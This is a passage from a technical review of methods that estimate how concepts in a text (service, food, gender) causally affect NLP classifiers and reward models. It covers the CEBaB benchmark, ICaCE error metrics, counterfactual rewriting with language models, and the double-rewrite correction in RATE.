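| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

BERT's ratings roughly tracked the human ratings. For changes from negative to positive, the four concepts ranked in the same order by effect size for BERT as for people, and BERT's effect for food was within 0.06 stars of the human one. Better service and ambiance raised BERT's ratings more than they raised people's.

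Part of that gap may come from the choice of reviews. For any one review, changing the service from bad to good must change the rating by as much as changing it from bad to unmentioned and then to good. The human averages for these two steps are 0.91 and 0.53 stars, which add up to 1.44, but the average for the direct change is 0.98, so the averages must come from different sets of reviews.

The gap does not affect how CEBaB scores an explanation, because the reference effects come from the classifier and not from the human ratings.

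### The ICaCE error

An explanation method receives a review and reports the effect of a concept as a list with one number per class. The ICaCE error is the distance between this list and the reference effect, averaged over N edit pairs:

ICaCE error = (1/N) Σ Dist(reference effect, reported effect)

Abraham and colleagues used three distances. Suppose that a classifier has three classes (negative, neutral and positive) and that replacing the rude waiter with a friendly one changes its probabilities by r = (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3). A method reports m = (−0.2, 0, 0.2). The norm of a list, written ‖r‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which gives 0.51 for r and 0.28 for m. The distances are:

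Euclidean distance: ‖r − m‖ = √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.25

difference in norm: | ‖r‖ − ‖m‖ | = 0.51 − 0.28 ≈ 0.23

cosine distance: 1 − (r · m) / (‖r‖ ‖m‖) = 1 − 0.14/0.144 ≈ 0.03

The cosine distance depends only on the directions of the two effects. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when their directions are unrelated and 2 when they are opposite, so 0.03 means the method had the direction almost right. The difference in norm compares their sizes and shows that the reported effect was too small. If the method had swapped the classes and reported (0.2, 0, −0.2), its difference in norm would still be 0.23, but its cosine distance would be 1.97. The Euclidean distance is affected by both kinds of mistake and would rise to 0.79.

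### Six methods and a simple baseline

The 2022 comparison covered six published methods. CONEXP, which compares averages, reports the same effect for every review. S-Learner trains a logistic regression to predict the classifier's output from the four concept labels, then changes one label and reports the difference in the prediction. TCAV finds a direction in the representation that separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures how sensitive the output is to a small step in that direction. ConceptSHAP divides the credit for an output among the concepts according to what each one adds to every combination of the others. INLP projects the concept out of the representation, and CausaLM trains a second classifier on a language model whose representation no longer encodes the concept.

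Abraham and colleagues added a baseline called approximate counterfactuals, which uses another real review in place of the missing one. To estimate how a friendly waiter would have changed the classifier's output for the lobster review, the match must be a review that praises the food, ambiance and service and does not mention noise. Gat and colleagues give a toy example of such a match: "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." The baseline picks at random from the reviews with the right four labels, so the chosen review may otherwise have nothing in common with the original. It then reports the classifier's output for the chosen review minus the output for the original. Separate classifiers predict the concept labels, so nobody has to label a new review by hand.

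The appendix of the CEBaB paper gives the following errors for the five-class BERT classifier, averaged over five training runs. The random method outputs the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

| Method | Knows the new value | Uses labels of all concepts | Euclidean | Cosine | Difference in norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | yes | yes | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | yes | yes | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
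| CONEXP | yes | no | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | no | no | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | no | no | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | no | no | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | no | no | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | no | no | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the baseline did best overall. It was clearly the best at estimating the size of an effect, and INLP tied with it on direction, since the difference between 0.59 and 0.61 is within the variation between training runs. But S-Learner had the lowest Euclidean error and was close behind overall, with a mean of 0.64 across the three distances, compared with 0.62 for the baseline.

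The ranking also varied with the classifier. For GPT-2, S-Learner did at least as well as the baseline on all three distances. But for a BERT model with two classes, the baseline had a Euclidean error of 0.19, and the next best methods had 0.31.

A method that always reported no effect would have a Euclidean error and a difference in norm that both equal the average size of the true effects. TCAV's two figures are nearly equal (0.82 and 0.78) and INLP's are fairly close (0.80 and 0.73), which suggests that both methods reported effects close to zero. On EEEC, however, INLP greatly overestimated effects, so its errors have no consistent direction that a user could correct for.

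By the same reasoning, always answering "no effect" would have given a Euclidean error of about 0.8, no worse than the baseline's. A substitute review produces effects of a realistic size, but they vary a lot at random because its writer may praise the same things more or less warmly than the original writer did. The Euclidean distance penalizes that variation. The baseline's win is therefore stronger evidence that the other methods are weak than that the baseline is accurate on individual reviews.

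### What each method had to work with

The ranking partly reflects the information each method received. The baseline and S-Learner received the concept's new value, along with predicted labels for all four concepts. CONEXP received the old and new values. The input to the other four methods specified which concept was changing but not its new value.

CausaLM and INLP can only remove a concept, so they are suited to two of the six possible changes, from positive to unknown and from negative to unknown. In 39% of CEBaB's edit pairs, the two texts express opposite opinions, and removal is only part of that change. If a review complains about the waiter, removal should still give the right direction, because deleting the complaint and replacing it with praise both raise the rating. But if the review does not mention service, adding praise and adding a complaint have opposite effects, and the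 CausaLM and INLP estimates are the same for both. Scoring them only on removals would have been a fairer test.

INLP's tie on direction is impressive under these conditions, and Abraham and colleagues suggest extending it to use the missing information. They suspect INLP beat CausaLM because it edits the explained model's own representation, while CausaLM trains a new model. Results for other classifiers don't consistently support this explanation. For GPT-2, CausaLM did better, with a cosine distance of 0.82, while INLP's was 1.00, the same as random.

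CausaLM was designed to estimate an average over many texts, TCAV to count how many texts a concept pushes toward a class, and ConceptSHAP to divide a model's accuracy among concepts. Abraham and colleagues adapted all three to predict changes in probability for single reviews. They gave CausaLM's adversarial task a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 in the original experiments, which may have left more of the concept in the representation.

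TCAV used a direction trained to separate reviews that mention a concept, favorably or not, from reviews that don't. Moving toward "mentions the food" could mean praise or a complaint, which may be why TCAV did no better than chance at predicting the direction of effects. ConceptSHAP used directions learned in a similar way.

In 2023, Gat and colleagues reran the baseline alongside a random match, a review chosen only for having the new value of the treated concept, so its other concepts may differ. For BERT, the random match had a Euclidean error of 0.96, a cosine distance of 0.62 and a difference in norm of 0.49, compared with 0.81, 0.58 and 0.45 for the baseline. Matching the other concepts reduced the Euclidean error, but the random match did nearly as well on direction and size. Much of the baseline's advantage over CausaLM and INLP in estimating size may come from knowing the new value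 and giving the classifier a real text to score.

Later methods have much lower errors on CEBaB than those reported in 2022. These methods rewrite the review with a language model, learn which reviews to match, or train a proxy model on edited pairs.

### Whether the diner would have written the edit

The ICaCE error treats a worker's edit as the true counterfactual text. But the workers were not at the meals, and they edited the reviews about 12 years later. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, calls the edits approximate counterfactuals. It distinguishes the background that shapes a diner's experience from the background that shapes the writing. An editor who keeps most of the words also keeps much of the diner's style, but can only guess what else the diner would have written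 differently. If the waiter had been friendly, the diner might have opened with the service or mentioned the waiter's advice about the wine.

Editors also follow rules that diners don't. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) describes a dataset that predates *CEBaB*, for which workers changed a review's overall sentiment under instructions to keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. CEBaB's workers likewise had to hold everything but one concept constant. That instruction is correct under CEBaB's causal graph, but if better service would also have made the diner kinder about the decor, the edit captures only the direct effect of service.

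Some edits changed more than the chosen concept. Abraham and colleagues print a random sample that includes two edits of the same review. One was supposed to make the ambiance negative and reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The other was supposed to hide the diner's opinion of the ambiance and reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The two form an edit pair for changing ambiance from negative to unknown, but the rating rises from 1 star to 5 because the diner's opinion of the whole visit has changed. In another case, a worker who had to add a complaint about noise replaced "a HOTEL restaurant" with "an extremely loud restaurant". The new text no longer mentions the hotel, so any effect of that word on the classifier is counted as an effect of noise.

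CEBaB contains two different edits for 176 combinations of review and goal, which gives some idea of how much the wording matters. Most of these pairs had majority ratings no more than one star apart, and Abraham and colleagues consider the effect on the final ratings minor. But one star is about as much as better service adds to the average human rating, so a reference effect for a single review is much less reliable than an average over hundreds. The variation also limits how low the ICaCE error can go, because a method that predicted the effect of one edit perfectly would be wrong about the other. Running the explained model on both edits would show how large this unavoidable error is.

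Abraham and colleagues also checked whether individual workers had a recognizable style. A RoBERTa model correctly identified which of the ten most active workers had written a text 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the workers were hard to tell apart. A more relevant test would be whether a model can distinguish edited reviews from untouched ones, since a style shared by all the workers could influence the classifier in every pair.

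Despite these problems, the reference effects correctly measure how much the classifier's output changes when one text replaces the other, but it is uncertain how much of that change is due to the concept.

Toker and colleagues, who instead use texts from a simulated causal process, object that scoring methods against human edits rewards them for imitating human editing. This objection is weak against the 2022 results, because none of the methods wrote text and the winning baseline used reviews that look nothing like edits. It is more serious for language models that rewrite reviews, since they tend to make the same small changes as people when the texts are short and simple.

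## Having a language model rewrite the text

Workers took about two months to edit CEBaB's reviews by hand. A program could make the same kind of edit to any new review, producing a counterfactual text that any classifier could then score. Such programs existed for a few simple concepts well before language models could rewrite a whole review.

### Word swaps and rules of grammar

The simplest programs replace words from a list, as Feder and colleagues did with the names and pronouns in EEEC. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) describes a similar system for financial texts that replaces single words with their antonyms. Somebody has to compile each list by hand, and the list works for only one task.

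In languages with more grammatical agreement, changing one word forces changes in others. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, wrote a program that changes the gender of a noun in Spanish sentences such as "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code). The program uses a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. It replaces "programador" with the feminine "programadora" and follows the tree to the words that must agree with it, so "El" becomes "La" and "talentoso" becomes "talentosa". The second "el" stays the same because it belongs to "código".

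These rules apply to real sentences, which are more varied than templates. When Amini and colleagues added the edited sentences to their data, probes that predicted gender from sentence representations dropped from over 90% accuracy to around 60%. Much of the earlier accuracy had come from features that are only correlated with gender.

The program changes grammar without regard to meaning, so it turns "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" (the woman gave birth to 6 babies) into a sentence about a man giving birth. That suited Amini and colleagues, who wanted to separate grammatical gender from meaning, but such a sentence would be a strange input for a classifier of medical notes. They also had to leave out inanimate nouns, because a word like "puente" (bridge) has only one gender. Grammar rules also can't turn a description of bad service into one of good service.

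### Edits that flip the decision

Trained editors are more flexible. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences from existing counterfactual datasets. The user picks a type of edit, such as negation or deletion, and can blank out the words to replace. These controls concern the form of the edit more than its meaning, so the user can't specify that the new text should describe better service. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) tested Polyjuice for changing references to sensitive attributes. For each text, the researchers generated 16 candidates, half of them with the sensitive words blanked out, and kept the best one that passed their filters.

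*Polyjuice* produces its edits without consulting the explained model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes how to get an explanation from them, which is to keep the edits that change the model's prediction most. MiCE goes further and uses the explained model to guide the search. Its aim is a small edit that changes the decision to a chosen alternative, and it works in two stages:

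1. Train an editor. Hide the words that most affect the explained model's output, according to its gradients, and train the language model T5 to fill the gaps when given the label.
2. Search for an edit. Hide part of a new text, give T5 the label that the explained model did *not* choose, and generate 15 ways to fill the gaps. Vary the share of hidden words to find a small one that suffices, and stop when the decision changes.

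MiCE changed the classifier's decision for all 5,000 movie reviews in its test while altering less than a fifth of the words on average. One review of a war film was full of praise and ended with "7/10". Changing the rating to "4/10" made the classifier label it negative. Ross and colleagues then looked at the 902 reviews where MiCE had changed at most 5% of the words. To make a review positive, MiCE removed "4/10" far more often than its frequency would predict, and to make one negative it removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the score, sometimes regardless of the rest of the review.

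MiCE is a good way to discover a shortcut that nobody had thought to look for, but it doesn't measure a concept's effect. It searches for an edit that changes the decision in a chosen way, whereas estimating an effect requires changing the concept and measuring how the output changes. The results can be very different. Suppose a classifier gives two reviews probabilities of 0.45 and 0.10 of being positive, and better service would add 0.06 to the first and 0.30 to the second. Only the first decision flips, although the effect on the second review is five times as large.

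Searching for large changes also inflates the estimate. If ten equally good rewrites with a friendly waiter raise a score by between 0.05 and 0.25, a filter that picks the largest change will give an estimate of 0.25. The smallest edit that flips a decision need not correspond to any one concept. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people changed, so there can be several different ways to flip the same decision.

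Researchers still work on flipping a classifier's decision, often under the name of counterfactual generation. A prompt in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) defines a counterfactual review as one with the fewest edits needed to change its classification. *iFlip* (2026) evaluates edited texts by how often they change the prediction, how similar they are to the original and how fluent they are. A rewrite that makes the waiter friendly without changing the prediction would fail on the first measure, even if it correctly showed that the classifier ignores service.

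### Prompting for one changed concept

Gat and colleagues used language models for the other aim in 2023. Their method estimates the effect of a named concept in five steps:

1. Read the causal graph and list the concepts that must stay fixed.
2. Ask a language model to change the treated concept in the text and keep the listed concepts as they are.
3. Run the explained model on the original and on the rewrite.
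4. Subtract the first output from the second.
5. Repeat with several rewrites and average the differences.

For K rewrites x̃₁ to x̃_K of a text x, the estimated effect is:

ICaCE(x) ≈ (1/K) Σ [f(x̃ₖ) − f(x)]

For the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," the language model has to make the service positive while preserving the diner's opinions of food, ambiance and noise. Three rewrites might mention a friendly waiter, an attentive waiter and a waiter who could not have been nicer. If the classifier assigns the original a 0.55 probability of being positive and the rewrites 0.85, 0.80 and 0.90, the estimated effect is the average increase, 0.30. A single rewrite would mix the effect of better service with the effect of its particular wording.

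To estimate the average effect over a population, the method uses every text, whatever value the concept has in it. The language model rewrites bad-service reviews to describe good service and good-service reviews to describe bad service. For reviews that don't mention service, it writes both versions. For each review, the method then subtracts the classifier's output on the bad-service version from its output on the good-service version. The average of these differences is the estimate of CaCE.

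The rewrites do not depend on the classifier being explained, whereas MiCE's edits do. A developer choosing among several classifiers can therefore run them all on the same rewrites and compare how much a concept such as gender affects each one's predictions.

Gat and colleagues tried three rewriters. Two used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), one with instructions alone (zero-shot) and the other with three examples of human edits (few-shot). The few-shot version needs only 12 human edits for the four concepts in CEBaB. The third was a much smaller T5 model, fine-tuned on CEBaB's pairs of original and edited reviews.

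### What the prompt should hold fixed

The instruction to preserve other concepts encodes the causal assumptions. Many reviews in a language model's training data describe good service and good food together, so a model asked only to improve the service might also make the description of the lobster more positive. The rewrite would then resemble a typical good-service review, and comparing it with the original would be confounded in the same way as comparing averages.

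Mediators need different treatment depending on the question. The choice between direct and total effects makes no difference under CEBaB's graph, but it does in the earlier example where good service also made diners like the ambiance more. For the review "Excellent lobster, but lousy decor and rude waiter", the two prompts would be:

| Effect | Instruction | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Make the service positive. Keep food, noise and ambiance the same. | Excellent lobster and friendly waiter, but lousy decor. |
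| Total | Make the service positive. Keep food and noise the same. Better service may affect the opinion of the ambiance. | Excellent lobster, lovely decor and friendly waiter. |

The prompt should not require the model to keep a collider, such as the star rating, unchanged. If a review ended with "Three stars" and the model had to keep those words while making the description of the service more positive, it might add a new complaint to justify the rating.

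Gat and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of prompt with GPT-4 on a patient's message about a severe cough, a sore throat and a changed sense of taste. In their causal graph, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, so the loss of taste has to stay fixed. The cough can also cause the sore throat, which is therefore a mediator. When they asked for a weaker cough with both other symptoms fixed, GPT-4 changed only the cough. When they told it that a cough could affect the throat, one rewrite left the sore throat nearly unchanged and another made it milder.

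That variation is appropriate, since a weaker cough need not cure a sore throat, but the total effect also depends on how often the mediator changes. In the ambiance example, a rewrite gains 0.7 if it praises both service and ambiance and 0.3 if it praises only the service. Seven of ten rewrites should praise both, which gives an average effect of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the language model improves the ambiance in only two of ten, the estimate is 0.38. Gat and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest weighting the rewrites to restore the right proportions. This requires knowing those proportions, but a causal graph shows only which variables affect which others.

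An experiment by Toker and colleagues suggests that the problem is real. They tested four prompts with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, on job applicants' statements from a simulated causal process. Changing an applicant's gender can also change mediators such as education and work experience, and the reference effects are total effects, which include those changes. The prompt that matches total effects fixes the confounders and tells the model that the mediators may change. Its average error was 0.57, compared with 0.54 for fixing every other concept, 0.55 for fixing only the confounders and 0.59 for specifying only the change itself. It therefore ranked third, although Toker and colleagues call it the best of the four. The differences are small, but fixing every other concept is meant for direct effects and still came closest to the total effects, so Gemini's guesses about the mediators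 may have added more error than leaving the mediators unchanged.

### Ranking effects in the right order

Someone checking a hiring classifier may not need exact effects. It may be enough to know whether gender influences the scores more than experience does. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if it gets such rankings right. For any two concept changes C₁ and C₂, with S as the score that the method reports:

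E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] exactly when CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

Gat and colleagues argue that any faithful explanation method must rank causes correctly by the size of their effects, because a method that puts two causes in the wrong order misdescribes how the model decides. A method could meet this requirement even if it reported every effect at ten times its true size.

They then prove that methods based on approximated counterfactuals are order-faithful for every data-generating process. They also prove that any method that uses only the observed texts, the model's outputs and the values of the treated concept can fail, because for every process there is a slightly modified one, with a different classifier, in which the method ranks some pair of changes wrongly.

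The first part rests on the definition of an approximated counterfactual. If x* is the true counterfactual text and x̃ the rewrite, then:

f(x̃) = f(x*) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

The explained model may score individual rewrites too high or too low, as long as the errors average to zero. The average output for the rewrites then equals the average output under the true intervention, E[f(X) | do(C = c′)]. Subtracting the same average for c gives exactly CaCE. If every reported effect has the right average, the ranking is also right.

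The proof depends almost entirely on the definition, and whether ChatGPT's rewrites satisfy that definition is an empirical question. One obvious way to fail is for the language model to write too enthusiastically about waiters. Suppose the true effects are 0.25 for food and 0.20 for service, and this enthusiasm adds 0.10 to every service estimate. The method then reports 0.30 for service and ranks it above food. Averaging more rewrites would reduce random variation but leave this bias in place. The condition is stricter than necessary for ranking concepts correctly, since adding the same 0.10 to both estimates would preserve their order. It is enough that the errors for two concepts differ by less than their true effects do. But this has to hold separately for each model being explained, because a stock phrase may affect some classifiers' predictions more than others'.

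For the second part, Gat and colleagues add a hidden confounder whose influence can't be detected in observed data. In a simplified version with restaurants, suppose the true effects on a classifier's score are 0.30 for service and 0.20 for food, and that service is bad on understaffed evenings and good on all others. A second classifier gives the same score as the first, except that it adds 0.20 when service is bad and subtracts 0.20 when the restaurant is understaffed. In the observed reviews, the two adjustments always occur together and cancel, so both classifiers give every review the same score. A method that uses only these data therefore explains both classifiers the same way, ranking service above food.

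An intervention separates the two adjustments. Making the service good on an understaffed evening leaves the deduction in place, and making it bad on a well-staffed evening triggers the bonus alone. Moving from bad to good service therefore gains 0.20 less than it used to, so its effect drops to 0.10, below that of food. The old ranking is now wrong. (In the published proof, the two adjustments have the opposite signs, which would raise the effect of service to 0.50. Swapping them repairs the argument.)

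The new classifier is unusual because it reacts to understaffing even when nothing in the text reveals it. Gat and colleagues give the classifier access to this hidden variable to keep the notation simple, and note that the variable could instead modify the text before the classifier receives it. The result shows that no method of this kind is reliable in every case, but it doesn't show how often such methods fail on real data.

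The construction also suggests that careful rewriting can preserve traces of unmeasured confounders, which adjustment cannot account for. If understaffing leaves a trace in the text, such as a remark about a long wait for a table, an editor who changes only the description of the waiter's manners will keep that remark without knowing that it matters. A rewriter that removes or softens the remark loses this advantage, and the theorem assumes that such losses cancel out.

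Toker and colleagues turned order-faithfulness into a score for individual texts. They take two concept changes and check, for each class, whether the method and the reference agree on which change raises the probability more. Random guessing would score about 0.5. In the experiment with job applicants, the four prompts scored between 0.49 and 0.58. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns averages over many texts, but a user who asks about one applicant would get a ranking that is at best slightly better than chance.

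### Errors on restaurant reviews and tweets

The results on CEBaB were much better. Gat and colleagues used rewrites to explain five classifiers, DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of Llama 2, and compared the estimated effects with those of the human edits. The figures below are average ICaCE errors over the five classifiers, 24 concept changes and three distance measures:

| Rewriter | One rewrite | Ten rewrites |
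|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Few-shot ChatGPT | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Zero-shot ChatGPT | 0.32 | 0.29 |

For BERT, a single rewrite had a Euclidean error between 0.42 and 0.47. The baseline that had won the 2022 comparison, which substitutes a real review, had an error of 0.58 in the same test. Reporting no effect gave an error of about 0.8, which most earlier methods had failed to beat. Rewriting was therefore the first of these approaches to give reliable estimates for individual reviews, at least as measured against human edits.

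T5's win needs careful interpretation because it learned from edits by CEBaB's workers and was judged against other edits from the same project. It may have learned how to change a concept, how these workers phrased things, or both. ChatGPT came close with at most three examples, so imitation of these workers can't explain most of the result. T5 was also faster, taking 0.84 seconds per explanation compared with about 2.5 for ChatGPT, but someone must first collect pairs of texts to train it.

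For few-shot ChatGPT explaining BERT, averaging ten rewrites reduced the Euclidean error only from 0.45 to 0.42. If the errors for a given review were independent and centered on zero, averaging would have removed about two-thirds of the typical error due to rewriting. Most of the error must therefore come from something that all ten rewrites share, which could be a consistent tendency in ChatGPT's rewrites or a peculiarity of the one human edit used as the reference. These figures can't separate the two.

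Gat and colleagues repeated the test on tweets, with classifiers that predict whether the writer supports or opposes something, such as feminism or action on climate change. The concepts they changed were the writer's age, gender and job. There were no human edits, so GPT-4 wrote the reference texts and ChatGPT wrote the rewrites to be tested. With one rewrite, the Euclidean errors were 0.22 and 0.36 for the two classifiers, but the cosine distances were 0.74 and 0.65, where 1 means the estimated direction is unrelated to the true one. On CEBaB, the zero-shot cosine distances were between 0.26 and 0.35.

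Rewriting still beat every method that substituted a real tweet, so the conclusion from CEBaB held. But the estimates gave little information about which stance gained and which lost. One reason may be that some of these effects were small, which makes their direction hard to estimate. Another may be that a writer's job can show in a tweet in many ways. To turn a teenager's tweet about feminism into a farmer's, GPT-4 moved the scene to the fields and had the writer say "Gosh". Another model could reasonably choose other signs of farming, and a classifier might respond to them differently.

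### Rewriting with newer models

*Walk the Talk?* later extended the approach to language models that answer questions, whose answers can vary between runs. The researchers collect answers to the original and rewritten questions, then use a Bayesian model to estimate how the probability of each answer changes. They report each effect with a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the effect according to their model. The interval helps readers judge small effects, which they could not distinguish from chance by comparing only two outputs.

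In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) explain Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model rewrites the texts used to explain it, changing one concept at a time, and labels the concepts in every rewrite. If the intended concept has not changed, or if more than one or two others have, the model tries again up to five times with feedback on what went wrong. Each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for further changes. The rewrites are meant to provide enough varied examples to learn a causal graph, so the study doesn't compare them with reference effects.

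In an example from the paper, the task is to remove sensitivity to light from "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light". A possible rewrite is "I feel a strong headache since this morning", which removes the sensitivity to light but adds when the headache began. A diagnostic classifier may well respond to this addition, and a check against a fixed list of concepts will miss it unless the list includes the timing of symptoms. Better models may make fewer such changes, but fluency alone doesn't provide knowledge of the process that produced the texts. On LIBERTy, the simulated benchmark that Toker and colleagues built, rewriting with Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than substituting real examples from the dataset.

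## Correcting for unintended changes in rewritten texts

A language model that rewrites texts tends to repeat the same unrequested changes. For example, when prompted only to make the waiter in a restaurant review friendlier, the model may also correct the diner's spelling and add a compliment to the chef. If these changes affect the classifier's output, the estimated effect of service includes their effects.

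### Faults and the errors they cause

Suppose that good service instead of bad raises a classifier's score by 0.30, good food instead of bad raises it by 0.20, and correct spelling raises it by 0.05. Each fault then distorts the estimated effect of service in its own way:

| Fault | Example | Estimate | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept stays the same | One rewrite in five still describes a rude waiter | 0.24 | Label the concept in the rewrite |
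| Another concept changes | One rewrite in four also turns bad food into good | 0.35 | Label the other concepts before and after |
| The style changes | The language model always corrects the spelling | 0.35 or 0.25 | Compare spelling and length, or rewrite the text back and compare scores |

A rewrite that leaves the concept unchanged pulls the estimate toward zero. When another concept changes, the error has the sign of that concept's effect, so it can inflate, shrink or reverse the estimate. The error from a style change depends on the direction of the rewriting. The 0.05 for better spelling adds to the gain when the model turns bad service into good, but offsets part of the loss when it turns good service into bad.

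Some faults will not show up in the labels. *VoirDire* (2026), which concerns language models that judge other models' answers, splits the change in a judge's score into the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being judged, other side effects and noise. It requires only that the unintended parts be small compared with the intended one, so rewrites that are good enough to measure a large effect may not be good enough to measure a small one.

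Almost any edit can change a model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. Because the share of changed answers counts changes regardless of direction, unrelated changes cannot cancel out, and someone who saw only the first figure might attribute all of it to sensitivity to gender.

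Longer paraphrases change more answers, so Yang and colleagues compare each edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. They used this comparison to repeat an earlier medical triage study, which had reported that two Llama models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for colorful language and the smaller model. The test can still detect real effects, as it did in short biographies, where changing a man to a woman reliably lowered a model's log-odds of answering "professor" instead of "nurse" by about 0.5. But a paraphrase sometimes changes the meaning slightly, which makes the test stricter than intended, so a null result does not prove that gender has no effect.

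A related approach subtracts the effect of a placebo edit. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) studies models that answer questions from a supplied passage. It masks the correct answer in one copy of the passage and some other words in another copy, then subtracts the second loss in accuracy from the first. This cancels the effect of masking itself, which is the same in both copies.

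### Rewriting the rewrite

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to rewrites to explain reward models, which score a language model's answers to prompts. Developers use these scores to train language models to give better answers, so a reward model that favors long answers can lead to long-winded chatbots. A reward model outputs a single number instead of a list of probabilities, but the causal question is the same as for a classifier.

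Their method compares two rewrites with each other instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. Let R be the score and y a text that has the concept. Write y⁰ for y rewritten without the concept, and y⁰¹ for y⁰ rewritten to have it again. The two estimates for this text are:

single rewrite: R(y) − R(y⁰)

double rewrite: R(y⁰¹) − R(y⁰)

For a text that lacks the concept, the order is reversed. The language model first adds the concept to give y¹ and then removes it to give y¹⁰:

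single rewrite: R(y¹) − R(y)

double rewrite: R(y¹) − R(y¹⁰)

RATE averages the double-rewrite differences separately for texts that have the concept and texts that lack it. It then combines the two averages, weighted by group size, to estimate CaCE.

Suppose a positive review full of typos scores 2.0. Positive sentiment adds 1.0 to the score, and the language model always removes the typos, which adds 0.4.

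| Text | Sentiment | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | positive | yes | 2.0 |
| Rewrite | negative | no | 1.4 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | positive | no | 2.4 |

With a single rewrite, the estimated effect of sentiment is 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6. With a double rewrite, it is 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0, which is correct because neither of the two texts being compared has typos.

Single rewriting can still get the average effect right. A negative review with typos would score 1.0 and its positive rewrite 2.4, an apparent effect of 1.4. If half of the reviews are positive and all of them have typos, the estimates of 0.6 from positive reviews and 1.4 from negative ones average to the correct 1.0. But if only the positive reviews have typos, the negative ones give 1.0 and the average is 0.8. The bias in the average therefore depends on whether typos are more common in positive or negative reviews, much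 like the confounding that biases a comparison of averages.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. They divide everything about a text into the concept W, the features Z that rewriting never affects (such as the topic), and the features ξ that it may affect (such as spelling).

The first assumption is that each rewrite replaces ξ with a random draw from a fixed distribution, which is the same whether the model is adding the concept or removing it. The model need not fix every typo, but it must be equally likely to fix them in both directions. The second assumption is that the score is a sum, with no interaction between ξ and the rest:

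R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ)

Let b be the average of B(ξ) over the draws that rewriting produces. The expected double-rewrite difference is then:

[A(1, Z) + b] − [A(0, Z) + b] = A(1, Z) − A(0, Z)

A perfect counterfactual would keep the original ξ, so B(ξ) would also cancel and leave the same difference. The estimate for each text is therefore right on average. If the scores are also bounded, the error of the overall average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of texts. Reber and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient and serve to show that imperfect rewrites *can* give a valid estimate. A particular language model may not meet them.

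The second assumption may not hold for classifiers, because their probabilities can't exceed 1. Fixing the typos may raise one review's probability from 0.50 to 0.60, but it can add at most 0.02 to a probability of 0.98. Log-odds have no upper limit, so they are probably a safer scale for the subtraction.

### When the errors do not cancel

Suppose the language model also adds a charming detail that raises the score by 0.3 whenever it makes a review positive, and removes that detail whenever it makes a review negative. A positive review with typos scores 2.0, then 1.4 when rewritten as negative, then 2.7 when rewritten as positive again, so the double-rewrite estimate is 1.3 instead of 1.0. A negative review with typos scores 1.0, then 2.7, then 1.4, which also gives 1.3. The single-rewrite estimates are 0.6 and 1.7, which average 1.15. Double rewriting is less accurate here because every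 pair it compares contains a newly written positive text, while only half of the single-rewrite pairs do.

In a similar example from Reber and colleagues, an answer lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do for a student. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed this to "is unable to", and the score from the reward model ArmoRM fell from 0.107 to 0.039. After the second rewrite, the score rose to 0.109. Both estimates count the whole drop as an effect of sentiment, although the negative version also gives different information.

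Reber and colleagues suggest checking for leftover errors by changing the mix of texts, for example by making typos more common in positive reviews, and seeing whether the estimate changes. This would reveal an error that depends on the original text, but it would not detect the charming detail, which adds 0.3 regardless of the mix.

Double rewriting also gives the model two chances to leave the concept unchanged. If each rewrite succeeds 90% of the time, single rewriting recovers 90% of the effect on average, while double rewriting recovers 81% because both changes have to succeed. Faults that build up across rewrites also distort the estimate. If each pass makes the prose slightly more polished and this adds 0.1 to the score, the scores in the first example become 2.0, 1.5 and 2.6, and the estimate rises to 1.1.

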